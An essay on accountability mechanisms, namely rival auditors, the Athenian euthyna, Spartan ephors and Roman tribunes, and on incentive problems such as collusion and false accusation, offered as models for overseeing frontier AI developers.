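# Checks on powerful officials through rival auditors and divided powers, and their use as models for overseeing advanced AI developers

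## What must a check on an officeholder contain, and why might a rival supply it?

A check on an officeholder is an arrangement that lets other people find out how he uses his power and act on what they find. An officeholder here is anyone who uses power on behalf of others and can turn it to private advantage, such as a magistrate, a minister or a town treasurer. Athens examined every official when he left office, in a procedure called the euthyna. Sparta elected overseers with authority over its kings. James Madison, one of the framers of the United States constitution, defended a division of powers in which each branch of government can resist the others. More recently, writers on AI governance have proposed these designs as models for overseeing the companies that build the most capable AI systems.

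The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping, and Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, traces it to the decades after the Norman conquest of England. In 1085 William I required property holders to provide a count of their possessions, which royal agents listed in the Domesday Books. Rulers now owe an account to citizens instead.

A small case shows why an officeholder needs a check. A purchasing officer buys gravel for a town's roads and knows what each quarry would charge. The townspeople see only the finished road and the total bill, so they cannot tell whether he turned down a cheaper quarry. If his cousin owns the more expensive quarry, the officer can overpay by 200 and take half of the excess for himself. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act for it, but the agent knows things the principal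 does not and has different interests. A high bill may also have an innocent cause, such as a wet spring, so the principal cannot simply punish bad results.

The town can hire someone to inspect the official's work, but it then depends on two people instead of one. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985) lists many relationships with this three-level structure, such as shareholder, manager and worker, or voter, government and regulated firm. Most of the difficulties in designing a check come from the party in the middle.

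### The parts of a check

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever receives the account, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify his conduct, the forum can question him and pass judgement, and he may face consequences.

In the gravel case, the first requirement is information, which means someone must get hold of the quotes and the contract. Information alone is not enough, because the town could post every invoice on the town hall door without obliging anyone to read them or the officer to reply. A check also needs answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone entitled to ask. The officer may have a good reason for choosing the more expensive quarry, such as harder stone, and only questioning will bring out that reason or show that there is none. Judgement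 then requires a standard, such as a rule that the lowest adequate bid wins. The final requirement is a sanction, a penalty or loss of power that can follow a bad account.

Scholars disagree about whether the sanction belongs in the definition. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor only hands over information and commits himself to nothing. But he prefers the softer word "consequences", because ombudsmen in many countries cannot formally punish anyone and can still be very effective in obtaining redress. *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force* uses a shorter list, which requires only that those who hold others to account have information and can impose sanctions. The longer list is more useful for design because different people often hold the different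 parts. Many audit offices can expose waste and recommend improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so Parliament has to press the minister, who has to press the head of the agency. A check can fail at any of these steps even when the auditors did their work well.

Sanctions also need a target, which is hard to identify in a large organisation because many people contribute to each decision and some leave before the results appear. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can penalise the organisation as a body, its head, any member regardless of his part, or each person in proportion to what he did. The last option is the fairest but requires the forum to have the most information.

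A check must also allow time to act before the harm is done, a requirement that definitions of accountability tend to leave out. Accountability in Bovens's sense looks backward, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* likewise places it basically after the fact. This is tolerable for overpriced gravel, since the town can recover its money, but a late account of a needless war repairs very little. Bovens points out that officials who expect to answer for a decision often adjust it in advance, so a backward-looking check also prevents some harm, but only when the official expects to be held to account and minds the penalty.

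The familiar checks each supply different parts of these. In an audit, someone other than the person who used power or money examines that use against a stated standard. An audit produces findings but cannot stop anything by itself. A veto can stop a particular decision without proof of wrongdoing, but only if the decision comes before the veto-holder. Removal takes the official out of office but leaves his past decisions in force. Dividing powers changes the office itself. In the gravel town, one clerk would choose the quarry and another would release the money, so neither could complete the fraud alone. The separation of powers gives distinct functions of government to distinct bodies in this way, and checks and balances add some power for each body to block or correct the others. Papadopoulos's *Understanding Accountability in Democratic Governance* treats accountability between institutions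 in such systems separately from accountability through elections.

### When abuse stops paying

How large must the sanction be? Let g be the officer's gain from abuse, p the chance that a checker detects it, and f the penalty that follows. An officer who weighs only money, and neither seeks nor avoids risk, will stay honest when

p × f > g.

In an invented example, the officer gains 100 from the gravel fraud, has a one-in-two chance of being caught, and faces a penalty of 300 if caught. His expected penalty is 150, which exceeds his gain, so the fraud does not pay.

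Now suppose that the auditor earns 20 for an honest report. Once he has found the overpayment, a report would cost the officer 300, so any bribe between 20 and 300 leaves both of them better off. If they split the difference evenly, the bribe is 160. The officer has a one-in-two chance of having to pay it, so his expected cost is 80 and the fraud is profitable again. The auditor still detects half of all frauds, but he no longer reports them.

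Collusion is an agreement between checker and checked to hide abuse, and Tirole's paper gives a stark example. A worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. An inspector samples them and reports to an owner who cannot judge quality himself. If the owner can see every payment between the other two, he can get the truth cheaply by paying the inspector a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie. If hidden payments are possible, the inspector and the worker do best by agreeing to under-report the faults, and the inspector is not worth hiring at any wage. Tirole presents this as an extreme case. An owner who can observe some sign of true quality can tie the inspector's pay to it and recover part of the loss. What the worker gives the inspector need not be money, and in practice it usually isn't. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, whose studies of a French accounting agency and the state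 tobacco monopoly found that foremen sided with their employees most of the time and gave little reliable information about their own shops.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, model bribery and false accusation together. The bribe equals the fine multiplied by the enforcer's bargaining power, a number between zero and one. An enforcer may also threaten to frame an innocent person and collect the same sum for refraining. Bribery weakens deterrence because offenders pay less than the fine, and framing weakens it because people who obey the law may have to pay too. In their numerical example, a fine of $10,000 and an 11 per cent chance of detection deter everyone whose gain from the offence is below $1,100. With corruption, the threshold falls to $539, because offenders who meet an enforcer pay him $7,000 instead of the fine and innocent people face a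 3.3 per cent risk of having to pay the same amount.

One response is to pay the checker more for reporting. Polinsky and Shavell credit Becker and Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) with considering such rewards, along with bonds that enforcers would have to post. In the gravel town, a reward above 100 pushes the evenly split bribe past 200 and makes the fraud unprofitable again. A reward above 300 rules out any bribe, since the officer would not pay more than the penalty he is trying to escape. Becker and Stigler went further and advocated private enforcement of the law. *The Private Enforcement of Law* argued that private enforcers are clearly better in a smaller area than Becker and Stigler believed, and that the existing division of labour may be close to the best one.

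Rewards of that size are expensive, but a rival auditor can make them unnecessary. A rival auditor comes from a group whose interests conflict with those of the person under audit. If an auditor wants the purchasing officer's job, or wants the officer's party out of power, exposing the officer might be worth 350 to him. The officer can offer him at most 300, so he has no reason to accept, and the town gets an honest audit without paying for his honesty. The result is the same whether he acts from envy or ambition.

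This calculation holds only if the rival has nothing else to gain from the officer. If the rival has a fraud of his own to hide and would give 100 to keep it quiet, the officer can offer money and silence together worth up to 400, which makes a deal possible again. Rivals who take turns in office will often be in this position. The town needs an auditor whose interests conflict with the officer's on the matter under audit, and a difference of party or class does not guarantee that.

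The greater danger is a false charge, since a rival who gains 350 from exposing a real fraud may gain the same amount from inventing one. Suppose he can make a false charge stick with probability q. An honest officer then expects to lose 300q, while a dishonest one expects to lose 50, because he gains 100 and faces an expected penalty of 150. When q is greater than one in six, the honest officer expects to lose more than the dishonest one, so the deterrent fails as completely as it did with the corrupt auditor, even if nobody can bribe the rival. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same conclusion about rewards in general. High rewards suppress bribery but encourage framing, so the best reward is a compromise. The solution is to let the rival search the ledgers and bring the accusation, but have someone with no stake in the result hear the officer's reply and decide.

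Even then, the rival's incentives differ somewhat from the town's. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* repeats a warning from earlier work that enforcers who earn their income from detections may monitor less intensively than the public would like, because they expect strong deterrence to reduce their revenue. Similarly, a rival who profits from scandal may prefer to catch the officer after the fraud rather than warn him off it beforehand, which is a serious defect when the harm is irreversible.

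### Who guards the guards?

A neutral judge placed over the rival may be corrupt too. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes its title question from the Roman poet Juvenal, who asked it about guards whom husbands set over their wives. Plato was more trusting, and in the *Republic* Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. If Juvenal is right, each set of guards needs another set to watch it, and the series never ends.

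Hurwicz offers several ways to end the regress of guards watching guards, one of which is to arrange them in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 also watches guard 3, so three people are enough to leave no one unwatched. Hurwicz attaches the condition that watching succeeds in producing truthful behaviour. The solution depends mostly on this condition, because three guards who trust one another can divide the treasure. A circle is therefore more convincing when its members are rivals.

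Another answer is to rotate inspectors. Tirole argues that long relationships help people enforce hidden bargains, since each can repay the other later, and he sees this as a reason for consulting firms and for independent, mobile corps of civil servants. An inspector who will move on next year has less reason to do corrupt favors, because there is less time for them to be returned, but he also knows less about the place he inspects.

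Publicity exposes an official's conduct to more people than the official could bribe one by one. It works best when those people hold power of their own. Hurwicz's main example is the electorate. If first-level guardians are corrupt and their supervisors are elected, voters have a reason and the means to remove the supervisors, and supervisors who know this will watch their subordinates. The chain of guardians therefore ends with the voters, who are also the people the lowest guardians are supposed to protect. This check requires voters to hear of the abuse and to care about it more than about everything else on the ballot.

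Hurwicz also describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed part of it to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials, none of them elected, set up a sting that led to arrests. The sting advanced these officials' careers and protected them from blame. Hurwicz offers the story as casual observation, and one anecdote cannot show how often ambition checks corruption, but it does refute the claim that self-interest must corrupt every level. He also believes that some people, whom he calls "intervenors", will not take part in corruption and have the standing to discourage it in others, though he thinks they may be rare.

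### The same roles around an AI developer

AI oversight has its own names for these roles. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI systems. An outside evaluator is an organisation, separate from the developer, that tests the developer's models or safety practices. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the company with access to internal systems. An auditor, as in the gravel town, examines conduct against a stated standard, so measuring what a model can do without comparing the result to a standard is not an audit. A supervisor has continuing authority over the developer, usually from a law, and can demand information and impose consequences for what it finds. None of these titles determines who has stop authority, which is the power to halt a training run, release or deployment rather than only advise against it.

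## How did Athens audit its officials, and why did Aristotle want the people to audit the notables?

Most of what historians know about the audit of Athenian officials comes from the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a description of the city's government in the fourth century BC. Scholars generally attribute it to Aristotle's school rather than to Aristotle himself. Athens filled most of its civilian offices by lot, usually for a year, and let almost nobody hold the same one twice. The typical official was therefore an amateur who went back to his farm or shop when his term ended. The city examined him before he took office, several times during his term, and again when he left.

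### An official's year

Athens chose ten commissioners by lot to repair its temples and gave them thirty minas for the most urgent work. That was 3,000 drachmas, or 6,000 days' pay for a juror.

A new official first had to pass the dokimasia, a scrutiny before a court. The nine archons, who were senior magistrates, also faced the Council of Five Hundred. The *Constitution* records that each archon was asked who his parents and grandfathers were, where his family tomb stood, whether he treated his parents well, whether he paid his taxes and whether he had served on the required campaigns. These questions tested his standing as a citizen, not his ability to do the job. The examiners then asked whether anyone wished to accuse him. At one time, if no accuser came forward, a single vote was enough. The Athenians later made every member vote, in case a dishonest candidate had got rid of his accusers.

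Athens had three checks that could stop a bad official before his year in office was over. In each prytany, a tenth of the year during which the fifty councillors from one tribe presided over public business, the Assembly voted on whether the officials were doing their duty. A general who lost this vote went before a jury, which sent him back to his command if it acquitted him. Ten members of the Council, drawn by lot, also checked officials' accounts every prytany. Finally, any private citizen could report an official to the Council for breaking the law.

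The audit, called the euthyna (literally a "straightening"), began when an official left office. He could not leave Attica, the territory of Athens, until it was over. Efstathiou's *Euthyna procedure in 4th c. Athens* reconstructs the process in detail.

The audit started with an official's financial accounts, which he submitted to ten public auditors called logistai, drawn by lot from all citizens. Ten advocates helped them question him. An official who had handled no public money submitted a written statement that he had neither received nor spent any. The auditors took cases to a jury, and a herald invited anyone with an accusation to come forward. Historians are not certain whether every official went before the jury at this point or only those whose accounts looked wrong.

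An official whom the jury convicted of embezzlement or taking bribes paid ten times the amount he had taken. For an official who weighs only money, a tenfold fine makes theft of any size unprofitable if the chance of detection is above one in ten and he can pay the fine. For "unfair dealing", a lesser charge, the official paid only the sum that the jury assessed, or double if he was late. If that sum only equalled his gain, the fine could recover the money but could not deter anyone who had some chance of escaping the fine.

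An official who had passed the financial stage then faced complaints of every other kind. The Council chose ten examiners, the euthynoi, one for each tribe, and gave each of them two assistants. They sat during market hours beside the statues of the heroes the tribes were named after. Anyone who wished to accuse the official wrote his own name, the official's name, the alleged wrong and a proposed penalty on a whitened tablet. The *Constitution* gives a deadline for this, but the papyrus is damaged, and scholars read the number as either three days or thirty. Efstathiou thinks three is the better reading. If he is right, accusers had no time to investigate after the accounts were in and could only bring grievances they already held.

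The examiner read the tablet and decided whether there was a case to answer. He sent private wrongs to the judges who served the official's tribe and public wrongs to the thesmothetai, six of the archons, who brought such cases to court. Historians disagree about who then pursued the charge. MacDowell, an authority on Athenian law, thinks the accuser did. Efstathiou argues that the examiner put the case on the court's list himself, but that the accuser probably had to confirm the charge before trial. On either view, the city relied on volunteers, because a complaint could not reach trial unless someone backed it.

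A jury made the final decision. According to Harris, Leão and Rhodes (2013), in *Law and Drama in Ancient Greece*, 6,000 jurors swore the oath each year, out of roughly 20,000 eligible citizens. Most courts had about 500 members. Jurors were assigned to courts by lot on the day of the trial, and each carried a staff that matched the colour painted over his court's entrance, so he could not enter a different one. They voted in secret. An official who wanted to buy a verdict could not know whom to pay, and the *Constitution* comments that small bodies are easier to corrupt than large ones.

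The Council once had the final say over punishments. According to the *Constitution*, it lost that power after it sent a man named Lysimachus to the executioner. Another citizen rescued him, arguing that only a court could put a citizen to death, and a jury acquitted him. From then on the Council could still investigate and condemn, but a court had to confirm its decisions. The gravel town needed the same arrangement, in which a hostile party may bring the charge but someone else decides it.

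### The audit of Aeschines

Only one euthyna is known in detail. In 346 Athens sent envoys, including the politicians Aeschines and Demosthenes, to Philip II of Macedon over a peace treaty. The two men quarrelled on their return. Demosthenes asked the auditors to take his accounts first, to clear himself and to force his colleagues into the same examination. Aeschines arrived with witnesses to stop him and argued that Demosthenes had already passed his audit. The auditors sided with Demosthenes. The financial stage was brief, since the envoys declared that they had handled only travel expenses.

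Demosthenes and an ally, Timarchus, then lodged a complaint against Aeschines with the examiner for his tribe. Demosthenes thought an envoy had to answer for much more than correct bookkeeping: the truth of his reports, the advice he gave the people, his obedience to their instructions, his use of time, and above all whether he had done all this honestly.

Aeschines responded by prosecuting his accuser, Timarchus, under a law that barred men who had prostituted themselves from speaking in public. He won, and Timarchus lost his civil rights before any jury had considered the embassy. Demosthenes waited to revive the charge until 343, when the peace had become unpopular and a court had condemned another envoy, Philocrates, to death in his absence. The jury still acquitted Aeschines.

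The case partly fits the theory of the rival auditor, because Demosthenes wanted to ruin his opponent and pursued him for three years, which no salaried inspector would have done. But he timed the prosecution to suit the political situation, and he came to court long after the treaty was in force. Athens even sent Aeschines on another embassy to Philip within days of the complaint, while it was still pending.

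### Aristotle's case for audit by another class

In Athens, the auditors and most of the people they audited came from the same pool of citizens. In Book VI, chapter 4 of the *Politics*, Aristotle defends a different design, in which one class governs and another holds it to account. He makes this argument while describing what he considers the best kind of democracy, one whose citizens are mostly farmers.

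Aristotle starts with farmers, who he says are poor and busy, seldom have time for the assembly, and prefer profit to honour. Holding office would take them away from their work and bring them little. If they have any political ambition, the power to elect magistrates and call them to account satisfies it.

The great offices can then go to other people. Aristotle would fill them by election from citizens who own a certain amount of property, with more required for higher offices, or from those with special ability. All citizens elect the officials, audit them and sit in the courts. The notables accept the arrangement because they do not have to obey men they regard as their inferiors, and they govern justly because others will call them to account.

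Aristotle ends his argument by saying that everyone should be responsible to others, because where someone may do as he pleases, nothing restrains "the evil which is inherent in every man". He applies this to everyone and does not say that the rich are worse than the poor. Even the best available officeholder therefore needs to depend on people outside his own circle, and choosing good men does not remove the need to audit them.

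The class difference matters because Aristotle's farmers, unlike rivals who take turns in power, never hold the great offices and so have no frauds there to conceal. He also says that they do not covet other people's property, which would give them less reason to invent charges than a rival who hopes to take the official's place. But their contentment is also a weakness, because a farmer who rarely comes to town and does not want the office has little reason to spend his days searching the archives for fraud. Aristotle says who should judge the notables, but not who would investigate them. At Athens, ambitious politicians such as Demosthenes often did this, so members of the elite accused one another before a jury of ordinary citizens.

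Under this bargain, the notables keep the honour of office and the consent of the governed, and the people get protection from abuse without having to give up their work. In the second book of the *Politics*, Aristotle writes that Solon, the Athenian lawgiver of the early sixth century, gave the people only the power they needed, to elect officials and call them to account. Without it, Aristotle says, they would have been slaves and enemies of the other citizens. Solon reserved the offices for the wealthier citizens and excluded the lowest of his four property classes. Lockwood's *In Praise of Solon* argues that Aristotle regarded this division as an outstanding solution to the problem of how the people should take part in government.

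An audit by the other side can also help an honest official, because his opponents' approval is hard to dismiss. The *Constitution* describes a case from 403, after a civil war between Athenian oligarchs and democrats. Rhinon and his colleagues took office under the oligarchy and had to submit their accounts under the democracy. Nobody from either party complained, and the Athenians immediately elected Rhinon general. The peace terms also allowed the leaders of the fallen regime to join the amnesty if they submitted to an audit.

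The story about Solon is historically doubtful. Lockwood cites the historian Mogens Herman Hansen's observation that only Aristotle's *Politics* and the writer Isocrates credit Solon with giving the people both election and audit. *Eisangelia and Euthyna*, a study of impeachment and audit before the democratic reforms of the 460s, warns that most ancient references to that period come from fourth-century writers, who lived more than a century later. The Athens of Aristotle's own day did not match his model either. The law still required the treasurers of Athena to come from the richest class, but a poor man took the post if he was chosen by lot. The generals, whom the Assembly elected, came closer to Aristotle's model.

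Aristotle thought that having the people audit the notables required citizens who owned enough to live on and were too busy to meet constantly, and he praised old laws that limited how much land one person could own. He expected worse from a city of craftsmen, traders and labourers, who could come to the assembly at any time. Much of this is class prejudice, but it contains a serious point about incentives. The citizens who audit officials must be independent enough not to need the officials' favour, and they should not live on money from convictions.

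### Can people judge work they could not do?

Aristotle himself raises the objection to popular audit in the eleventh chapter of Book III. According to this objection, only a doctor can tell whether another doctor has treated a patient correctly. Likewise, people who know geometry should choose a geometrician, and people who can steer should choose a pilot. If government is a skill like these, the many should neither elect officials nor audit them.

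Aristotle's first answer is that a group can judge better than its individual members. Each person contributes some virtue and practical sense, as guests bring dishes to a shared supper, which can be better than a meal that one person provides. As long as the people are not "utterly degraded", each may judge worse than an expert, but together they may judge as well or better.

The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, later made one version of this claim precise by considering jurors who vote independently on a question with a right answer. If each of 501 jurors is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 99 per cent of the time, but if each is right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong about 99 per cent of the time. A large jury therefore magnifies whatever tendency its members already have, which makes Aristotle's proviso about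 degraded people very important. The independence condition is harder to meet, because Athenian jurors all heard the same speeches and a skilled speaker could mislead hundreds of them in the same direction.

His other answer is that in some arts the maker is not the best judge of the product. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges the dinner better than the cook. Citizens live with the results of government, so they know things about it that officials may not.

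This argument is persuasive for faults that people can feel. Someone who lives in a house will notice a leaking roof but may not discover a weak foundation until a wall collapses. The euthyna gave jurors some help with hidden defects. The auditors and their advocates examined the accounts before the jury voted, so the jurors did not have to find missing money themselves. Lockwood adds that an audit jury reviews an official's acts and accounts, and does not have to settle technical questions such as which naval strategy to follow against a particular enemy.

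Aristotle then considers the complaint that it is absurd for people of small means and any age to judge generals and treasurers, who need a large property to qualify for office. He replies that the individual juror holds no power, since the court decides as a body, and that its members together own more property than the few who hold high office. This answers the complaint, but it would persuade only someone who already believes that property is evidence of good judgement.

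### What went wrong

Athenians called a man who brought charges for profit or out of spite a sykophant. Poddighe and Loddo (2022) study a speech by Demosthenes in which a man struck from the citizen register says that sykophants allege everything and prove nothing. Once a year the Assembly heard complaints against such accusers, up to three against citizens and three against resident foreigners. Athenians could also prosecute someone in court for using an accusation as blackmail. In most public cases, an accuser who won less than a fifth of the votes had to pay 1,000 drachmas.

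Aristotle believed that the jurors' own interests were part of the problem. In the fifth chapter of Book VI, he complains that popular leaders get the courts to confiscate property to please the people, and that they indict notables but not members of the popular party. He recommends fewer state trials and heavy penalties for groundless accusations. He also proposes that confiscated property become sacred instead of going into the public treasury. The penalty would deter wrongdoing just as much, but the people who voted to convict would gain nothing from it. Fining accusers would also discourage some honest ones.

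People who wanted to get rid of all accusers could exploit complaints about them. When a group of oligarchs, the Thirty, took power in 404, they began by killing the professional accusers, which the *Constitution* reports pleased the city greatly. They also abolished the courts' supreme authority. Within a short time they had killed at least 1,500 people, and nobody was left who could call them to account.

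The most notorious punishment of Athenian commanders came two years earlier. After a naval victory at Arginusae, the generals had failed to pick up shipwrecked sailors and blamed a storm. In Xenophon's account, which eManual Alte Geschichte gives in English, a citizen named Euryptolemus proposed trying each general separately. The Assembly first agreed, then reversed itself and decided to judge them all by a single vote. It condemned eight and executed the six who were in Athens, and the Athenians soon repented. This was a failure of popular judgement, but it was not a euthyna, because the Assembly itself acted as the court and denied the generals the separate hearings that a jury trial would have given them.

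Fear of such verdicts could also make commanders worse at their work. Thucydides reports that in 413 Nicias, one of the generals besieging Syracuse, refused to withdraw a failing army partly because he expected the Athenians to condemn him on a false charge of bribery. He said he would rather be killed by the enemy. The delay helped to destroy the expedition. Nicias had other reasons for staying, including a belief that Syracuse was running out of money, so his case does not show how often the audit made officials timid. It does illustrate a danger that the tenfold fine for theft did not pose to an honest treasurer, who knew he had not stolen. A general who lost a battle honestly might still have to persuade a grieving jury that he had not taken a bribe.

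Political speakers could steer the city without holding an office that was subject to audit. In a speech of 330 BC (translated on Perseus), Aeschines complained that corrupt officials used to ally themselves with the leading speakers and obtain votes of thanks before their accounts were due. He said jurors then found it awkward to convict men whom the people had just honoured, so even officials caught stealing went free. He was prosecuting Ctesiphon for proposing a crown for Demosthenes before Demosthenes had passed his audit. Demosthenes replied in *On the Crown* that a speaker should answer for foreseeing events and warning of them, but not for the courage of the troops or the skill of the general. Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes and left Athens.

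Speakers did face legal risks. Anyone who made an illegal proposal could be prosecuted, and the law that ruined Timarchus applied to men who addressed the Assembly. But these procedures tested whether a proposal was lawful or a speaker was fit to speak, and bad advice could pass both tests.

Historians cannot say how well the system worked, because they do not know how many officials passed or failed. Few trials appear in the sources under the name of euthyna because, according to Efstathiou, a charge arising from the audit went to court as a separate legal action, and ancient writers often recorded it only under that action's name. The trials those writers describe had famous defendants, and nobody had a reason to write a speech about an official, such as a temple commissioner, whose accounts balanced.

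### Who the auditors were

The "people" who audited Athenian officials were a minority of the population. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could not take part. Male citizens could serve as jurors only if they were over thirty, owed no debt to the city and had not lost their civil rights. Women could still be audited, since the law, according to Aeschines, covered priestesses as well as priests. Aristotle himself lived in Athens as a resident foreigner, so he could neither elect an official nor judge one.

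Audit by a rival class protects the class that does the auditing. An Athenian jury had every reason to punish a treasurer who stole from citizens, but much less reason to punish one who mistreated the slaves in his charge. The jurors also answered to nobody for their verdicts. An old juror in Aristophanes's comedy *Wasps* counts it among the pleasures of his job that he, unlike every other officeholder, never faces an audit. *Dangerous Counsel*, a study of accountability and advice in ancient Greece, quotes Aeschines's contrary boast that everyone in the city who had taken part in public affairs was accountable.

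## What happened when a separate board was set over the rulers?

Athens did most of its auditing when an official left office. That would have been little use in Sparta, where the most powerful men held office for life. These were the two kings, who came from separate royal families and commanded the army, and the twenty-eight elders who sat with them in council, all over sixty when they took their seats. Sparta supervised these men through a separate board of five magistrates, the ephors or "overseers", who could act at any time of the year.

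### The ephors and the kings

Historians know less about Sparta than about Athens, because the Spartans were secretive and most surviving descriptions are by outsiders who admired or disliked them. Cartledge (2000) writes in *Spartan Justice?* that any citizen in good standing could stand for election as an ephor, probably before the whole citizen body. Ephors served for one year and almost certainly never again. The number of citizens fell so steeply between about 480 and 370 BC that nearly every Spartan probably had a turn. Most ephors were therefore ordinary men who held enormous power for a short time.

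According to Xenophon's *Constitution of the Lacedaimonians*, the ephors could fine anyone they chose and demand payment on the spot. They could also remove officials, imprison them and charge them with capital crimes. Xenophon, an Athenian who admired Sparta, was most impressed by how quickly they acted. Other cities let elected officials rule as they liked until their year was over, he writes, but the ephors punished an offender as soon as they saw him break the law, as despots and the presidents of athletic games do. Two ephors also went with a king on campaign.

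The ephors had almost everything a check requires, but they lacked a fixed standard for judging conduct. Sparta had hardly any written laws, and earlier rulings did not bind the ephors, so they largely decided for themselves what counted as an offence.

Every month the ephors and the kings exchanged oaths. According to Xenophon, the king swore to reign by the established laws, and the ephors swore on the city's behalf to keep the kingship unshaken as long as he did so. Everyone rose when a king appeared except the ephors, who stayed in their official chairs. According to Plutarch's *Life of Agis*, the ephors also watched the sky every ninth year on a clear, moonless night. If they saw a shooting star, they suspended the kings for offending the gods until an oracle intervened on the kings' behalf.

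The ephors could not convict a king by themselves. They held a preliminary inquiry, and if they found a case to answer, he went before a court of the twenty-eight elders, the five ephors and the other king. In 403 this court tried King Pausanias. Sparta had installed the Thirty at Athens the year before, then sent Pausanias there with an army, and he had let the Athenians restore their democracy. *Description of Greece*, a guidebook that a travel writer also named Pausanias wrote more than five centuries later, records the vote. Fourteen elders and the other king voted to convict. The other fourteen elders and all five ephors voted to acquit, so the king kept his throne by nineteen votes to fifteen, when without the ephors he would have lost by one vote.

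One of the five, Nausikleidas, had accompanied the army and supported the king's policy. He knew better than the elders what had happened at Athens, but he was also judging a decision he had favoured.

Eight years later Pausanias faced a second trial, for failing to support another Spartan army adequately and, again, for being soft on the Athenian democrats. This time the court convicted him and he went into exile. Spartan law had no rule against trying a man twice for the same act. Cartledge concludes that Sparta's interest decided such trials, as understood by whoever had the most supporters on the court.

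In 378 King Agesilaos swayed the trial of Sphodrias, a Spartan commander who had invaded Athenian territory in peacetime. Sphodrias was so sure he would be convicted that he did not come home for the trial, but the court acquitted him because Agesilaos said that Sparta needed such soldiers. The citizens as a body never judged anyone, so Agesilaos had to persuade at most seventeen other people. He had reigned for about twenty-two years, long enough for most of the elders to have won their seats during his reign. Ephors served for only a year and could not build up such influence. Cartledge therefore rejects the description of Sparta as "the state of the ephors" and regards kings, elders and ephors as parts of a single oligarchy.

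### Aristotle's verdict

Aristotle thought the ephorate held Sparta together. He argued in *Politics* II.9 that a constitution lasts only if every part of the city wants it to. The Spartan kings wanted theirs to last because it honoured them, and the nobles because they could join the council of elders. The people were content because any of them could become an ephor and share in the highest office. Aristotle did not know whether the lawgiver had planned this or been lucky.

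He thought much less of the ephors' conduct. Very poor men often held the office, and their poverty made them easy to bribe. He described a recent affair involving Andros in which certain ephors took money and did their best to ruin their own city. Their power was so great, and so close to tyranny, that even the kings had to court them. He also called the method of electing them childish and complained that they lived loosely while other citizens endured very strict discipline.

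Aristotle praised popular audit by farmers, who judged in large numbers and had enough to live on. The ephors, by contrast, numbered five and decided by majority, so a king who feared for his throne needed to bribe only three of them. Aristotle wanted the ephors to be elected by a better method and to judge by written rules instead of their own opinion, but he did not want to close the office to the people.

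Many of Sparta's elders had taken bribes, and Aristotle thought they should answer to someone. He anticipated the objection that every Spartan magistrate already answered to the ephors. He said this power was too great for the ephors, and that Sparta should have supervised its elders in some other way, which he did not describe.

### Who audited the ephors?

An ephor could face an examination after his year in office, probably before the next board. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle tells of a former ephor whose examiner asked him whether his fellow ephors had deserved to be executed. He said yes. The examiner then asked whether he deserved death too, since he had supported the same measures. "Not at all," he replied, because they had acted for bribes and he had acted from conviction. The story shows that the examination could end in execution, but also that it came only after the ephors had acted.

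It also let each new board act against the last one. Plutarch describes how a young king, Agis, tried to cancel debts and redistribute land in the late 240s. Agis got an ally, Lysander, elected ephor. Lysander announced that he had seen the shooting star, then prosecuted the other king, Leonidas, who opposed the reforms, for having children by a foreign wife. Leonidas lost his throne to his son-in-law. As soon as Lysander's year ended, the new ephors prosecuted him for proposing the reforms.

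Lysander persuaded Agis and the new king that the ephors had authority only when the kings disagreed. The two kings then removed the ephors and appointed others, including Agis's uncle, who was deeply in debt. The uncle had Sparta cancel debts first, then kept finding reasons to delay the distribution of land. He added a thirteenth month to the calendar to collect an extra month's taxes, and he went to work with an armed bodyguard. Leonidas soon returned, dismissed these ephors and chose his own. One of the new ephors, Amphares, had borrowed expensive clothes and cups from Agis's mother and, according to Plutarch, did not want to return them. The new ephors seized Agis and condemned him to death in prison while a crowd outside demanded a trial before the citizens.

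Leonidas's son Cleomenes ended the contest in 227. Plutarch says in *Life of Cleomenes* that the king bribed the ephors to send him to war. He took with him the citizens most likely to oppose him and marched them about until they asked to be left behind in Arcadia. Then he returned to Sparta with his mercenaries. His men attacked the ephors at supper and killed four of them, along with about ten people who came to help them. The fifth ephor, Agylaeus, played dead, then crawled into a small temple of Fear and locked the door. He came out the next day, and the king's men spared him.

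Cleomenes exiled eighty citizens and removed all the ephors' chairs except one, which he kept for himself. He told the assembled citizens that the first ephors had only been assistants the kings left behind to judge cases while away at war, and that later ephors had gradually taken power until they drove out kings and killed them without trial. He was defending a massacre, and Plutarch drew on Phylarchus, a historian who favoured Cleomenes. The complaint about executions was still fair, since the ephors had killed Agis without trial.

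The ephors could order a king's arrest, but the king commanded the soldiers, so their power depended on his willingness to obey. The board was also so small that Cleomenes could destroy it with a few swordsmen, who surprised the ephors at supper. He could not have done the same to Athens's 6,000 jurors. Sparta got its ephors back only after King Antigonus Doson of Macedon defeated Cleomenes in 222 BC.

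### Tribunes, judges and censors

Rome's tribunes of the plebs began as protectors of the plebeians, the citizens outside the hereditary patrician families. According to Roman tradition, the plebeians walked out of the city in 494 BC over debt and harsh treatment, refused to fight, and came back when the patricians allowed them officers of their own. An assembly of plebeians elected the tribunes each year, and no patrician could stand for the office. The number of tribunes eventually rose to ten.

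A tribune could veto a magistrate's act, a bill or a decree of the Senate, but only in person, so he kept his door open at night and did not sleep outside the city. He had no soldiers, but the plebeians had sworn to treat anyone who harmed a tribune as an outlaw whom any citizen could kill. This made him harder to attack than an ephor, at least while the plebeians were willing to enforce their oath. He could not veto the acts of a general in the field. Tribunes could also propose laws and prosecute former magistrates, but they could not dismiss a consul the way ephors dismissed officials.

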